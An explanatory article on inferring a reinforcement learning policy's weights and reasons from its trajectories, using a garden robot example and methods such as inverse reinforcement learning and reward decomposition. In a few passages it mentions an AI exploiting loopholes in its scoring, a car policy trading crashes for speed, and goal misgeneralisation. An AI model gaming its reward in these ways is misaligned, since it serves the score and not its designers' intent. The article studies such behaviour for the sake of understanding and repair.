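# Inferring a Reinforcement Learning Policy's Reasons from Its Behaviour

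## What does it mean for a trained policy to weigh one thing against another?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical scores. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, driving systems and chatbots. They write a formula that scores what the agent does, let the agent act many times, usually in a simulation, and adjust it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The result is usually a neural network that acts competently but comes with no explanation of its choices, some of which surprise the people who trained it. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) mentions robotaxis that braked needlessly hard near cyclists, and warehouse robots that drove at one another at speed and swerved at the last moment, until three of them collided and started a large fire. Anyone repairing such a system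 needs to know why it acts as it does, and often its behaviour is the only evidence available.

A state is the situation at one moment, such as where a garden robot is and what is around it. An action is one of the things the agent can do in that state. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions as the policy runs. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks that action and the probability that the environment produces that next state and reward. A trajectory therefore depends on both the policy and the environment, so a robot that ends up in a ditch may have steered into it or slid.

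### A robot and a flower bed

Suppose a robot has to cross a garden to a door. Its reward function, the formula that scores it during training, gives +10 for reaching the door, −1 for every step, and a further −1 for every step onto the flower bed. A short route takes 4 steps, 2 of them onto the bed. A long route takes 10 steps and avoids the bed. The designers train the robot in simulation, place it at the start, and watch it take the long route every time.

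The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. The short route returns 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 and the long one 10 − 10 = 0, so the robot's detour is a mistake by the designers' own scoring. Many designers also discount later rewards, multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The return is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ at 0.9, and the flower bed at the second and third steps of the short route, that route still wins, by about 2.1 to −2.6. The order reverses only with a much steeper discount. At 0.3, the long route comes out slightly ahead because the door is too far away on either route to count for much, while the flowers are close. The designers of this robot used no discount (γ = 1), so discounting in their scoring rule does not explain the detour.

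Steps taken and flowers crushed are considerations, which are features of outcomes that an agent's choices respond to. A weight is how much of one consideration the agent gives up for another. The reward function penalises a bed cell as much as a step, but the robot takes 6 extra steps to avoid 2 bed cells. If it trades steps for cells at a fixed rate, and if it knows what both routes involve and can take either, that rate is at least 3 steps per cell. A single choice sets no upper limit, so the rate could be 3 or 300.

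Sometimes the reward function explains a trade-off. Rachum and colleagues trained a simulated car on a four-lane highway with a penalty of 1 for a collision and rewards of up to 0.4 per time step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. Over the first million time steps the car learned to slow down and hold the right-hand lane, and its survival score rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million it had reached 0.85. Then the car began to speed up and crash more often. No hidden motive is needed to explain this, because two and a half time steps at full speed earn as much reward as a collision takes away, and in their simplified analysis the reward from the extra speed exceeded the penalties from the extra crashes. The flower-bed robot is puzzling because the same kind of calculation counts against what it does.

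### Why a policy can part from its reward

An agent usually stops receiving rewards once its training ends. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) explains that an agent with a single reward has no further use for the reward signal once it has stopped learning, provided its environment does not change. The paper gives the example of robots that learned to fold clothes and open doors in rooms fitted with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. The engineers needed that equipment to compute the reward, and could remove it afterwards without affecting the policy.

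Their paper is about an exception. Some agents pursue several objectives at once and combine them by a rule other than a weighted sum, such as "maximise whichever objective has done worst". For example, a first move might give a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) on two objectives, at random, and the second move might let the agent choose between the same two rewards. The right choice depends on which reward came first. An agent that keeps a running total can always finish with 4 on both objectives, while one that sees only its present state guesses wrong half the time, so its worse objective averages 2. An agent of this type has to keep receiving rewards, or estimates of them, for as long as it acts. The flower-bed robot is of the common type, which does not need them. When it turns away from the bed, it has its sensors and its network, but the −1 is not present in either.

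In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we can assume only that reward shaped the network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it, and that an agent that scores well need not be pursuing the score. His simplest case is an agent that receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, where the goal is also the only red object. Training that selects for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and don't plan with an explicit model of the world. Some readers doubted the particular departures from reward that he expected.

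If the reward and the features that accompany it always coincide in training, selection is equally strong for policies that follow either. If they differ even slightly, the policy that follows the reward scores higher. The flower-bed robot's detour earns 0 when 4 was available, so long enough practice in this garden, with enough trials of both routes, should have removed it. Any explanation of the detour must therefore also explain why training left it in place. Perhaps most of the practice gardens had a way round the bed that took no extra steps. In those gardens, a robot that treats a bed cell as a penalty of 1 and a robot that treats it as a penalty of 5 walk the same path and earn the same score, so the designers' −1 does nothing to correct the second robot.

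### Rival explanations of the detour

At least five accounts fit what the designers saw.

- The robot learned a stronger aversion to the bed than the reward function called for.
- It wrongly expects the bed to be dangerous. Its world model, the implicit picture of what its actions cause, may treat soil as something that traps wheels.
- It cannot steer there. The short route may need a tight turn that it never mastered.
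- It kept a habit from earlier training, perhaps from a stage when a fence closed the short route.
- It likes something else on the long route, such as a stretch of smooth paving, and the flowers have nothing to do with it.

The second account needs no odd weights. Suppose the robot uses exactly the designers' scoring, but its world model puts a 60 per cent chance on the first bed cell trapping it for good. If the run ends there, it has taken two steps, one of them onto the bed, for a return of −3. The robot therefore expects the short route to return 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−3) = −0.2 on average, which is worse than the certain 0 from going round. With the right values and one false expectation, it makes the same detour as a robot that puts a very high weight on protecting the flowers.

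The accounts predict different behaviour once conditions change. A robot averse to flowers should go round them in other gardens too, at least when the detour is not too long. One that expects soil to trap it should avoid a ploughed strip with no flowers in it, and one drawn by paving should follow the paving, even past the door. Following the paving past the door would be goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it met in training. The accounts also call for different repairs. Changing the flower penalty is sensible if the robot is averse to flowers, but it would do almost nothing for a robot that cannot make the turn.

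### Four things "why" can ask for

Part of the difficulty is that "why" can mean either "how come" or "what for". Miller (2017) takes this distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field. "Why are planets spherical?" is a "how come" question, answered by physics, while "Why are ball bearings spherical?" is a "what for" question, answered by the designer's reason for the shape. A trained policy doesn't fit neatly into either category. Nobody designed the detour, so it doesn't serve an engineer's purpose, but it looks much more purposeful than the shape of a planet.

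Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposes studying machines with the four questions Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour: its function, its mechanism, its development in the individual, and its evolutionary history. The answers complement each other, so fully understanding a bird's song requires knowing both how the bird learned it and how it evolved in the species. For a single trained agent, mechanism and development matter most. Mechanism is the computation in the network that produces the action, and development is how practice and scoring during training shaped that network. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a poker program whose play might be traced to how it represents the state of the game.

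That leaves the what-for side, which divides into motive and belief. A motive is what the agent acts as if it were pursuing or avoiding, and a belief is what it acts as if it expected. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) define a motivation for X as a pattern in the agent that favours the actions it believes will lead to X, which combines the two. They add that this is a model of how inputs lead to outputs, and they don't claim that the network contains any part resembling a motivation or a belief. Even this modest definition has two unknowns, the motive and the belief, so an observer who sees only the action has to assume one to infer the other.

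The statements "it avoids flowers", "it expects to get stuck", "a fence used to stand there" and "this group of units suppresses the left turn when the camera shows petals" answer four different questions about the robot, so several can be true together. For example, the robot might have a strong aversion whose history is a heavier penalty early in training and whose mechanism is that group of units. The five accounts above conflict only where they give different answers to the same question. When two people argue about whether the robot "really" detours out of habit or out of aversion, one may be talking about history and the other about motive.

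Of the four, motive and belief are the most useful for predicting what a policy will do next. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) treats this as the only reason to ask what drives a policy, because policies that behave almost identically in training can act very differently afterwards, depending on what drove the behaviour. Its example is an AI that exploits loopholes in its scoring. If the AI does so because it seeks reward for its own sake, a more capable successor with the same motive has reason to find new ways to get it. If the AI has instead learned narrow tricks tuned to the training tasks, those tricks are unlikely to carry over into new strategies.

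### Why this rather than that

Miller reports, as one of the most important findings in the literature, that people explain why P happened rather than Q, even when nobody mentions Q. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls P the fact and Q the foil. Rachum and colleagues illustrate the terms with a barn fire. "Because there was oxygen in the barn" is true but unhelpful, since the neighbours' barns had oxygen too and did not burn. A good explanation cites something in the history of the fact that is missing from the history of the foil, such as a lit cigarette in the hay.

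The explanation for the robot's long route depends on the foil. If the foil is standing still, the robot took the long route because of the door. If the foil is the short route, the door can't explain the choice, since both routes reach it. The explanation must then come from the differences between the routes: two bed cells, six steps, the tight turn and the paving. A question about weights is always contrastive because a weight describes an exchange between two options. A careful investigator will choose a foil that differs from the fact in as few respects as possible, and the two routes in this garden differ in at least four.

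Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification. A justification shows that a decision was good but does not necessarily describe how it came about. "The long route spares the flowers" justifies the detour, but it would be just as true if the robot had taken that route only because it could not turn left.

### Acting as if

Economists have long faced the gap between what people choose and why they choose it. A person who takes an apple over an orange reveals a preference for the apple. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, the proposal was highly influential, but economists have largely not followed it. For a neural network, we can still use the weaker idea that a pattern of choices can show an agent to be acting as if it had certain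 preferences.

*Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?*, a question posted on an online forum, proposes applying this directly to RL policies. A researcher would put a policy through many choices, following different histories, and check whether a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, could represent them. Where outcomes are uncertain, the researcher would check the choices against the axioms of expected utility theory, under which an agent ranks gambles by their average utility. The poster also asks how the results are affected by shifts in the environment, limited computation and training on human feedback. The poster acknowledges that passing such a test would not show that the network internally maximises anything, and that failing it would not make the system safe. The poster expects the approach to be much easier than analysing the network's internals,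 but much less informative.

The tests can still show conclusively that there are no weights to find. A single ranking requires that an agent which chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where this fails. Three boxes each hold a red, a green and a blue ornament. Box 1 beats box 2 on the red one, box 2 beats box 3 on the green, and box 3 beats box 1 on the blue, while in each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive. The choices form a cycle, so no assignment of values to the boxes can reproduce them. A policy whose network responds to whichever difference stands out, and ignores small ones, could choose between routes through a garden in the same way, making a trade-off each time without any single rate at which it trades one thing for another.

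Even when the choices are consistent, they show only that the robot acts as if entering a bed cell were at least as bad as taking three steps, and it would act that way under most of the five accounts. Revealed preference summarises the pattern that an explanation has to account for. To infer a motive from that pattern, an observer must also assume or know something about what the robot expects and what it can do.

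### Behaviour as a number

It helps to state exactly which pattern needs explaining. Rachum and colleagues complain that work on explaining reinforcement learning uses the word "behaviour" freely without defining it. They define a behaviour measure as any function m: Π → ℝ, where Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. It assigns a single number to a whole policy, and the number is higher the more strongly the policy shows the behaviour. To measure tailgating, they collect situations in which the car is close behind another and average the probability that it does anything other than slow down. For the robot, one could collect positions beside the bed and average the probability that it steps away.

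Contrastive questions can be put in the same form. "Why the long route rather than the short one?" becomes a question about why π(long | start) − π(short | start) is large, where "long" and "short" stand for the first step of each route. We can also hold the action fixed and vary the scene, asking how much more likely the robot is to turn away when the flower bed is there than when the designers have replaced it with gravel. This second difference is some evidence about whether the flowers affect the robot's choice.

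Some patterns are invisible in any single choice, which is why it helps to work with whole policies. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in answer to one request in ten. Each pick is defensible on its own, and the fault appears only when the picks are taken together. The relative weight a policy gives to two things is also a pattern of this kind. A single detour might be chance, but the rate at which the policy trades one thing for the other can be seen over many choices that vary how much it must give up.

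The definition allows any function of the policy, including the expected return, but the measures Rachum and colleagues recommend use only action probabilities at a fixed set of situations, so they take little computation and are easy to trace back through the network. The person applying the definition has to choose those situations carefully. A measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead will miss a policy that pulls out at 10 metres, and a policy's probabilities may be arbitrary in situations it never visits. *BXRL* specifies the behaviour to be explained but does not provide methods for explaining it.

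To see what existing methods explain, Rachum and colleagues pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by target.

| What the method explains | Typical question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
| A single action | Why did it do that, just then? | 105 |
| Learning | How did the policy come to be this way? | 17 |
| A trajectory | Which moments decided the outcome of this run? | 11 |
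| Objectives | What is the agent optimising? | 3 |

By this count, fewer than one paper in a hundred addresses what the agent is trying to achieve. The true share is probably higher, because only one of the three surveys has a heading for objectives. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers into policies, sequences and actions, so it lists under actions a method that it describes as determining which goal the agent is trying to achieve. The count also seems to leave out most of inverse reinforcement learning, which calculates a reward function that would account for observed behaviour and which developed as a separate field. Even so, most of the papers counted address other questions. Many of the 192 policy papers replace the network with something easier to read, such as a decision tree that imitates it. A perfect tree for the flower-bed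 robot would contain the rule "if the bed is ahead, go round".

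## Can the weights be calculated from trajectories?

A rule such as "if the bed is ahead, go round" doesn't specify how far the robot will go to avoid the bed, which a weight does. Let b be the penalty for crossing one bed cell, measured in steps and inferred from the robot's choices. The short route has a total penalty of 4 + 2b and the long one 10, so b is greater than 3 if the robot takes the long route, as it usually does. Suppose the designers extend a fence so that the long route takes 14 steps, and the robot then walks straight across the flowers. Then 4 + 2b is less than 14, so b is less than 5.

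Two observations place b between 3 and 5. The training reward had b = 1, and this gap needs explaining. The designers could narrow the range further, since a detour of L steps tests whether b is above or below (L − 4)/2.

The arithmetic assumes that the garden has only two routes, that only steps and flowers matter, and that the robot never makes a mistake. Inverse reinforcement learning does the same kind of calculation with any number of routes and considerations, and allows for mistakes.

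### Rewards as weights times features

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard procedure, which begins by writing the reward as a weighted sum, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). φ is a list of features (numerical measurements of the considerations), and w is the list of their weights. For the robot, φ could record whether a move uses up a step, whether it lands on a bed cell and whether it reaches the door. The designers' weights are then (−1, −1, +10), and the task is to find the weights that the robot's behaviour implies.

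The feature expectation of a policy, μ(π), is the average total of each feature that the policy collects in a run. If the reward discounts later events, this total discounts them in the same way. For example, a robot that takes the long route in nine runs out of ten and the short route in the other averages 9.4 steps, 0.2 bed cells and 1 door per run. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's expected return is w · μ(π).

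If the observed policy π* is the best one for the weights w, then w · μ(π*) ≥ w · μ(π) for every other policy π. Each of these policies gives one inequality, and the one for the short route is b ≥ 3. But w = 0 satisfies all of them, since an agent that values nothing has no reason to prefer any route. Multiplying every weight by ten also doesn't change which policies are best, which is why b is a ratio. Theorists have proved that the ambiguity extends much further.

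Much of the field could tolerate the ambiguity because its aim was imitation. Apprenticeship learning, an early method, looks for a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's. Gammelli and colleagues show that such a policy's return is within ε of the demonstrator's under any weight vector with norm at most 1. An engineer can therefore copy a good driver without finding out what the driver cares about. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) observe that most work on inferring rewards uses the reward mainly as an intermediate mathematical step in imitating behaviour. Anyone trying to explain a detour needs the weights themselves, and successful imitation does not prove that the inferred weights are right.

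### Allowing for mistakes

A single slip by the robot could make the inequalities contradict one another. The usual remedy is a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent's reward governs its actions. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the agent follows a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w).

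Here f(τ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory. Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of return multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. In an environment with chance events, the formula also includes the probability of each move's outcome. This distribution has the greatest entropy of all those that match the demonstrator's average feature totals, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those totals.

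A program then searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. It adjusts them using the slope of the log-likelihood, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives as the recorded feature totals minus the totals expected under the current weights. In each round, the program calculates how an agent following the formula would behave with the current weights, and compares that agent's average steps and flower-bed cells with the robot's. If the agent treads on more flowers than the robot does, the program raises the penalty for flowers. It repeats this process until the averages match.

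With only two routes, the formula reduces to P(long) = 1/(1 + e^−(2b − 6)), because the long route's return is higher by 2b − 6. If the robot takes the long route nine times in ten, the estimate of b is about 4.1. If it takes that route every time, there is no finite estimate, because the fit keeps improving as b grows.

Even the figure of 4.1 depends on fixing the weight of a step at 1, which is an assumption about how error-prone the robot is. If a step weighs only 0.1, the robot responds weakly to every difference in return, and the same nine detours in ten imply a bed weight of 1.4, so b is 14. A second garden resolves the ambiguity. If the robot takes the 14-step detour there one time in ten, only one pair of weights fits both frequencies: 1.1 for a step and 4.4 for a bed cell, so b is 4.

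*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) gives a general condition for this to work. Its theorem guarantees that enough noisy human comparisons between trajectories will recover the weights to any chosen accuracy, provided that the differences between the options span every objective. The two gardens meet this condition for steps and flowers, since one detour takes 6 extra steps to avoid 2 bed cells and the other takes 10. But the routes don't differ in whether they reach the door, so no number of trials will reveal the door's weight.

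The formula assigns a probability to each trajectory separately, so the number of similar routes affects the estimate of b. Suppose the garden offers twenty slightly different 10-step detours and only one short cut. With b = 3, every route has the same return, but an agent obeying the formula would take a detour 95 per cent of the time because there are more of them. Taking a detour nine times in ten would now imply a b of only 2.6. Whether 2.6 or 4.1 is closer to the truth depends on whether the robot's network chooses among routes in this way, and the trajectories from that one garden can't show whether it does.

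### From limits to probabilities

Bayesian inference gives every possible value of b a probability instead of picking the best one. It starts with a prior, the probability given to each value beforehand, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that value, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the designers consider all values from 0 to 10 equally likely, then watch the robot go round once when the detour takes 10 steps and cross once when it takes 14. Under the formula, the probability of seeing both choices is 0.78 if b is 4, 0.49 if b is 3 or 5, and 0.02 if b is 1.

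The hard limits have become gradual changes in probability. The table gives the probabilities for b with a step weight of 1 (low noise) or 0.25 (high noise).

| Evidence | Noise | Probability that b is between 3 and 5 | Probability that b is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice in each garden | Low | 66% | 0.4% |
| Five independent choices in each garden | Low | 97% | Practically 0 |
| One choice in each garden | High | 29% | 8% |

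Hard limits rule out the designers' own value, b = 1. With noise, that value is only improbable, and how improbable depends on how much noise the designers assume. At the higher noise level, they should still take seriously the possibility that the robot weighs flowers as they intended and made a mistake.

The figures in the table apply only to independent observations, and repeated runs of a trained policy may not be independent. If the network always picks its most probable action and the simulation contains no chance events, five runs in the same garden will be identical. Counting them separately would raise the designers' confidence from 66 to 97 per cent without any new evidence, so they need to vary the garden to learn more.

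Inferring an agent's reasons requires some assumption about how it plans. Jarrett and colleagues cite a "no free lunch" result that someone who assumes nothing about the planner or its parameters can infer nothing useful from behaviour alone. They add that most of the literature goes to the opposite extreme and treats the demonstrator as ideal or nearly so. In their framework, the investigator divides the possible influences on behaviour into those to hold fixed and those to infer. When the designers calculate b, they hold fixed the robot's knowledge of the garden and its ability to steer, and infer only the weight. If either fixed assumption is false, the resulting error will end up in b.

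### Training a network to recognise weights

Fitting can be slow because many methods train a new agent for each set of weights they try. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) presents dynamic weight-based preference inference (DWPI), which does the slow training in advance. DWPI has three stages.

- They train an agent to act well under many different weightings. At the start of each practice run they draw a set of weights at random and give it to the agent along with what it observes. In the simplest environment they instead keep a separate table of action values for each weighting.
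- They run this agent under each weighting and record the total of each reward. Half the runs use its best actions. In the other half it also picks second- or third-best actions, so that the data include imperfect behaviour.
- They train a second network to work backwards from the reward totals to the weights that produced them, penalising it by the squared error of its guess.

After that, each new demonstration needs only one pass through the second network. The method suits simulated policies well because investigators with the simulator can generate as many labelled examples as they like.

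In Deep Sea Treasure, one of the test environments, an agent starts in the top left corner of a grid containing ten treasures. It loses 1 for every time step, and the run ends when it reaches a treasure. The weights for treasure and time add up to 1, so ω, the weight on treasure, is enough to describe the trade-off. Each treasure is the best choice for a range of ω, so the agent's choice can reveal only that range. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in an earlier preprint with the same main title, list the ranges beside their network's estimates. Four of the ten are below.

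| Treasure the agent chose | Values of ω that lead to this choice | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.07 |
| No. 8 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.26 |
| No. 9 | 0.34–0.50 | 0.42 |
| No. 10 | 0.51–1.00 | 0.75 |

An agent that values treasure and time almost equally goes to treasure 10, and so does an agent that puts no value on time. Their trajectories can be identical, so no method could distinguish the agents by this choice. Lu and colleagues therefore count an estimate as correct if it falls anywhere in the range of weights that lead to the same choice. The boundaries between ranges, which they call corner weights, are the points where two treasures tie, as the robot's two routes tie at b = 3. An agent's weights can be estimated closely if it chooses treasure 2, which has a narrow range, but only roughly if it chooses treasure 10.

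The estimates in the table lie close to the middle of their ranges because of the training method. When many weightings lead to the same trajectory, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of those weightings. The 0.75 for treasure 10 therefore depends on which weightings the experimenters sampled, and the agent's behaviour fits 0.6 or 0.9 equally well. In the garden, a network trained this way on values of b from 0 to 10 and shown only the 10-step detour would return about 6.5, the midpoint between 3 and 10. If it were trained on values from 0 to 100, it would return about 51.5 for the same detour.

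### How well does it work?

Agents in the other two environments weigh more considerations. In Traffic, an agent collects two items while cars move along the roads between them, and it weighs time, items, stepping on the road, collisions and bumping into walls. In Item Gathering, it weighs time, walls, items of three colours and the success of a second agent that collects red items. The last weight can be negative, which makes the agent compete with the second one.

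Lu and colleagues compared DWPI with two older methods. The projection method starts from a random weighting, trains an agent on it, compares the agent's reward totals with the demonstrator's, and repeats the process. Multiplicative-weights apprenticeship learning (MWAL) uses the comparison to adjust the weights, lowering the weight on any reward that the current agent collects more of than the demonstrator does. Half of the demonstrations contained imperfect behaviour.

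| Environment | DWPI against the projection method | DWPI against MWAL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (accuracy) | 20% higher | 42% higher |
| Traffic (error) | 94.91% lower | 98.12% lower |
| Item Gathering (error) | 75.24% lower | 75% lower |

In Deep Sea Treasure, DWPI placed every weighting in the correct range. It was also 50 to 95 per cent faster than the older methods, even counting the time to train both of its networks.

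The error in the 2024 paper is the squared difference between the reward totals that the true and the inferred weights produce. A low error shows that the inferred weights lead to similar behaviour, but not that they are close to the true ones. The 2023 preprint lists the weights themselves. Its "always safe" driver in Traffic takes a long path to stay off the road, much as the robot goes round the flowers. In this driver's true weights, the penalty for stepping on a road cell is ten times the penalty for a time step. From the driver's best runs, the network gave both a weight of 0.04, so it underestimated tenfold the ratio that explains why the driver keeps off the road. Its estimates for the large weights, on items and collisions, were almost exact (0.45 and 0.44), and the large weights dominate any average of squared errors.

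The preprint's results for Item Gathering contain a similar failure. A cooperative agent had a weight of 0.30 on red items and 0.15 on each of the other colours. From its best runs, the network estimated 0.07 for red and 0.28 for the others, wrongly ranking red lowest. Even so, DWPI did far better than the other methods. In Traffic, the projection method inferred a weight of zero on collisions for the always-safe driver, and MWAL put 99 per cent of the weight on time.

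These tests were also easier than explaining an unfamiliar policy. The demonstrators were the same agents that had supplied the training data, and each followed a weighted sum of the listed rewards. The network would also produce weights for a policy that had an odd habit left over from training, or one that traded considerations off at no fixed rate, because such policies still produce reward totals. Lu and colleagues leave to future work demonstrations by real people and objectives that do not combine as a weighted sum.

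### Several demonstrators, and cells nobody visits

Combining trajectories from agents with different weights could produce an average that describes none of them. Shah and colleagues address this by sorting trajectories into groups while estimating each group's weights. Their method uses the current weights to calculate the probability that each trajectory came from each group. It then refits each group's weights by maximum entropy, counting each trajectory in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group, and repeats both steps.

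The method also looks for hard constraints, meaning cells that no agent may enter whatever its weights. Shah and colleagues tested it on a six-by-six grid with grass, rocks and forbidden water. They used twenty shuffled, unlabelled trajectories, ten from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary cells that neither agent had happened to visit.

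The mistake follows from the formula, because forbidding an unvisited cell removes possible trajectories from the sum Z(w) but none of the recorded ones. The smaller sum makes every recorded trajectory at least as probable as before. The data can therefore never be evidence against such a constraint, and only a minimum required improvement stops the method from forbidding every unvisited cell. If the flower-bed robot had only faced the 10-step detour, this method could have marked the bed as forbidden, which is the same as an infinite b. The robot's single crossing in the second garden rules that out.

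### Weights at a single instant

The methods above all assume that an agent's weights stay the same throughout its trajectory. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) instead estimates a vehicle's weights at the moment of one decision, partly to capture momentary lapses of judgment. Howard, Hawes and Kunze used recordings of real road traffic and have not tested the method on reinforcement learning policies.

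They first simulate a range of actions the vehicle could have taken at that moment. They score each outcome on five measures: lane changes, distance to the vehicle ahead, a high final speed, a low final speed, and the absence of forces large enough to suggest a collision. They also give each outcome a target reward of e^−d, where d is its distance from what the vehicle really did, so the target is 1 for an identical outcome and close to 0 for a very different one. They then use linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce these targets from the five measures. Applied to the robot, the method would simulate routes across and around the bed and look for the weights that rank them by their resemblance to the one the robot took.

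This yields a full set of weights from a single decision, but it relies on a strong assumption. The target rewards measure how closely an action resembles the chosen one, which is not the same as how much the driver values it. If a driver could pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right and goes left, the right-hand option gets a low target even though the driver may have been indifferent. The result also depends on the scaling factors that balance a change of lane against a change of speed in the distance d, which Howard and colleagues set themselves.

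They tested the weights by using them to detect when one vehicle's action had caused another's. They removed the first vehicle's action from the simulation, let the second vehicle plan again with its estimated weights, and checked whether its plan changed. In 115 scenes from German motorways, the method found 83.5 per cent of the true links and achieved an F1 score of 0.768. (F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true, and a perfect score is 1.) This was much better than their previous reward-based method, but an older variant that did not use rewards scored even higher. The recordings contain no true weights to compare the estimates with, so the test supports the estimates only indirectly.

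Howard and colleagues suspect that the method missed some links partly because of their five measures. If the measures leave out something that matters to a driver, the regression may use others as proxies for it. None of the five rewards staying in a lane, and in one scene where a lane divided, the planned vehicles veered off the road both with and without the other vehicle's action.

### A consideration that is not on the list

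Stand-ins are a risk in other settings besides vehicles. All these methods start from a list of considerations that someone has written, and they explain the agent's behaviour by assigning weights to the items on it. If the real consideration is missing from the list, its weight can go to a stand-in, as in the garden example.

Suppose the robot weighs flowers exactly as the designers intended, with b = 1, but has also learned to prefer moving along walls, perhaps because walls often led to the door during training. Each cell it moves along a wall offsets the penalty for c steps, with c = 0.75. This is less than the penalty for one step, so the robot gains nothing by pacing up and down beside the wall. Both detours follow a wall for 8 cells, and the short route follows none. The short route has a total penalty of 4 + 2 = 6. The 10-step detour has a penalty of 10 − 8 × 0.75 = 4, so the robot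 takes it. The 14-step detour has a penalty of 14 − 6 = 8, so the robot crosses the bed instead.

These are the same two choices as at the start of the section, so designers whose list contains only steps and flowers will again conclude that b lies between 3 and 5, with 4 as the best estimate, although the true value is 1. The fit will be as good as before and won't reveal the error. The designers might then lower the flower penalty, which would do nothing about the walls.

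The size of the error follows from the algebra. With walls on the list, the two choices imply that b + 4c lies between 3 and 5. If the list leaves out walls, c is zero by default and the estimate of b becomes the whole sum, 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding walls to the list is necessary but not sufficient, since b = 4 with c = 0 and b = 1 with c = 0.75 fit these choices equally well. In both gardens the way round the flowers also runs along the wall, so the designers need trajectories from gardens where it doesn't.

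Such gardens can also reveal a consideration that the designers have overlooked. If a detour follows a wall for k cells, designers who ignore walls will estimate b at about 1 + 0.375k, which is near 4 in gardens with 8 wall cells, near 2.5 in those with 4, and near 1 where there is no wall. A weight that changes from garden to garden suggests that something is missing from their list. A noisy-choice model can hide this variation. If the designers pool all the gardens and also have the program estimate the noise, it can fit an intermediate b and count the remaining disagreements as the robot's mistakes. Estimating b separately for each kind of garden would keep the pattern visible.

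Another response is to learn the considerations along with their weights. *LEMUR* (2026) does this for agents that serve several people. It learns a set of objectives from different teachers' conflicting preferences, without rewards written in advance, and trains policies to balance them. The main experiments used scripted teachers. *LEMUR* relies on the teachers' preferences, but the designers of the flower-bed robot have only a record of where it went. A program could search that record for features that improve the fit, but it might find shade, damp soil or anything else along the same 8 cells just as easily as the wall.

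## Can a single choice be explained by what the agent stood to gain or lose?

Fitted weights summarise many choices, but designers who have just watched the robot turn left at the start may only want to know what it expected to gain by turning left or to lose by going straight on.

In one large family of agents, called value-based agents, a choice can be explained by the returns the agent expected. A value-based agent learns a number Q(s, a) for every action in every state, which estimates the return it will collect if it takes that action and then keeps choosing the best actions it knows. It picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the flower-bed robot works this way and correctly values the long route at 0, but values the short route at −0.2 when the true figure is 4. It takes the long route because 0 is more than −0.2. The designers now know that the estimate for the short route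 is wrong, but they can't tell from a single total what made it wrong.

Methods for explaining such a total differ in how much access they need. Two must run while the agent is training, and most of the others work from recorded trajectories.

### Splitting the return into its parts

Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced reward decomposition in 2019. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes it as splitting the single reward into a list of sub-rewards, which lets an investigator compare two actions by the sub-rewards each should bring. The robot would keep three estimates for each action, one for the door, one for steps and one for the flower bed. After every move it would update each estimate from the matching part of the reward, and it would choose actions by the sum of the three.

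If the estimates were accurate, the long route would score the same as the short one on the door, 6 worse on steps and 2 better on flowers. The total would be −4, so the robot would take the short route. It took the long route, so at least one part of the estimates is wrong. The table shows three errors, each of which would give the short route a value of −0.2. Each entry is the estimate for the long route minus the estimate for the short one.

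| What the robot has learned about the short route | Door | Steps | Flower bed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil will probably trap it | +6 | −7.2 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| It will probably miss the tight turn | 0 | −1.8 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Each bed cell has a penalty of 3.1 | 0 | −6 | +6.2 | +0.2 |

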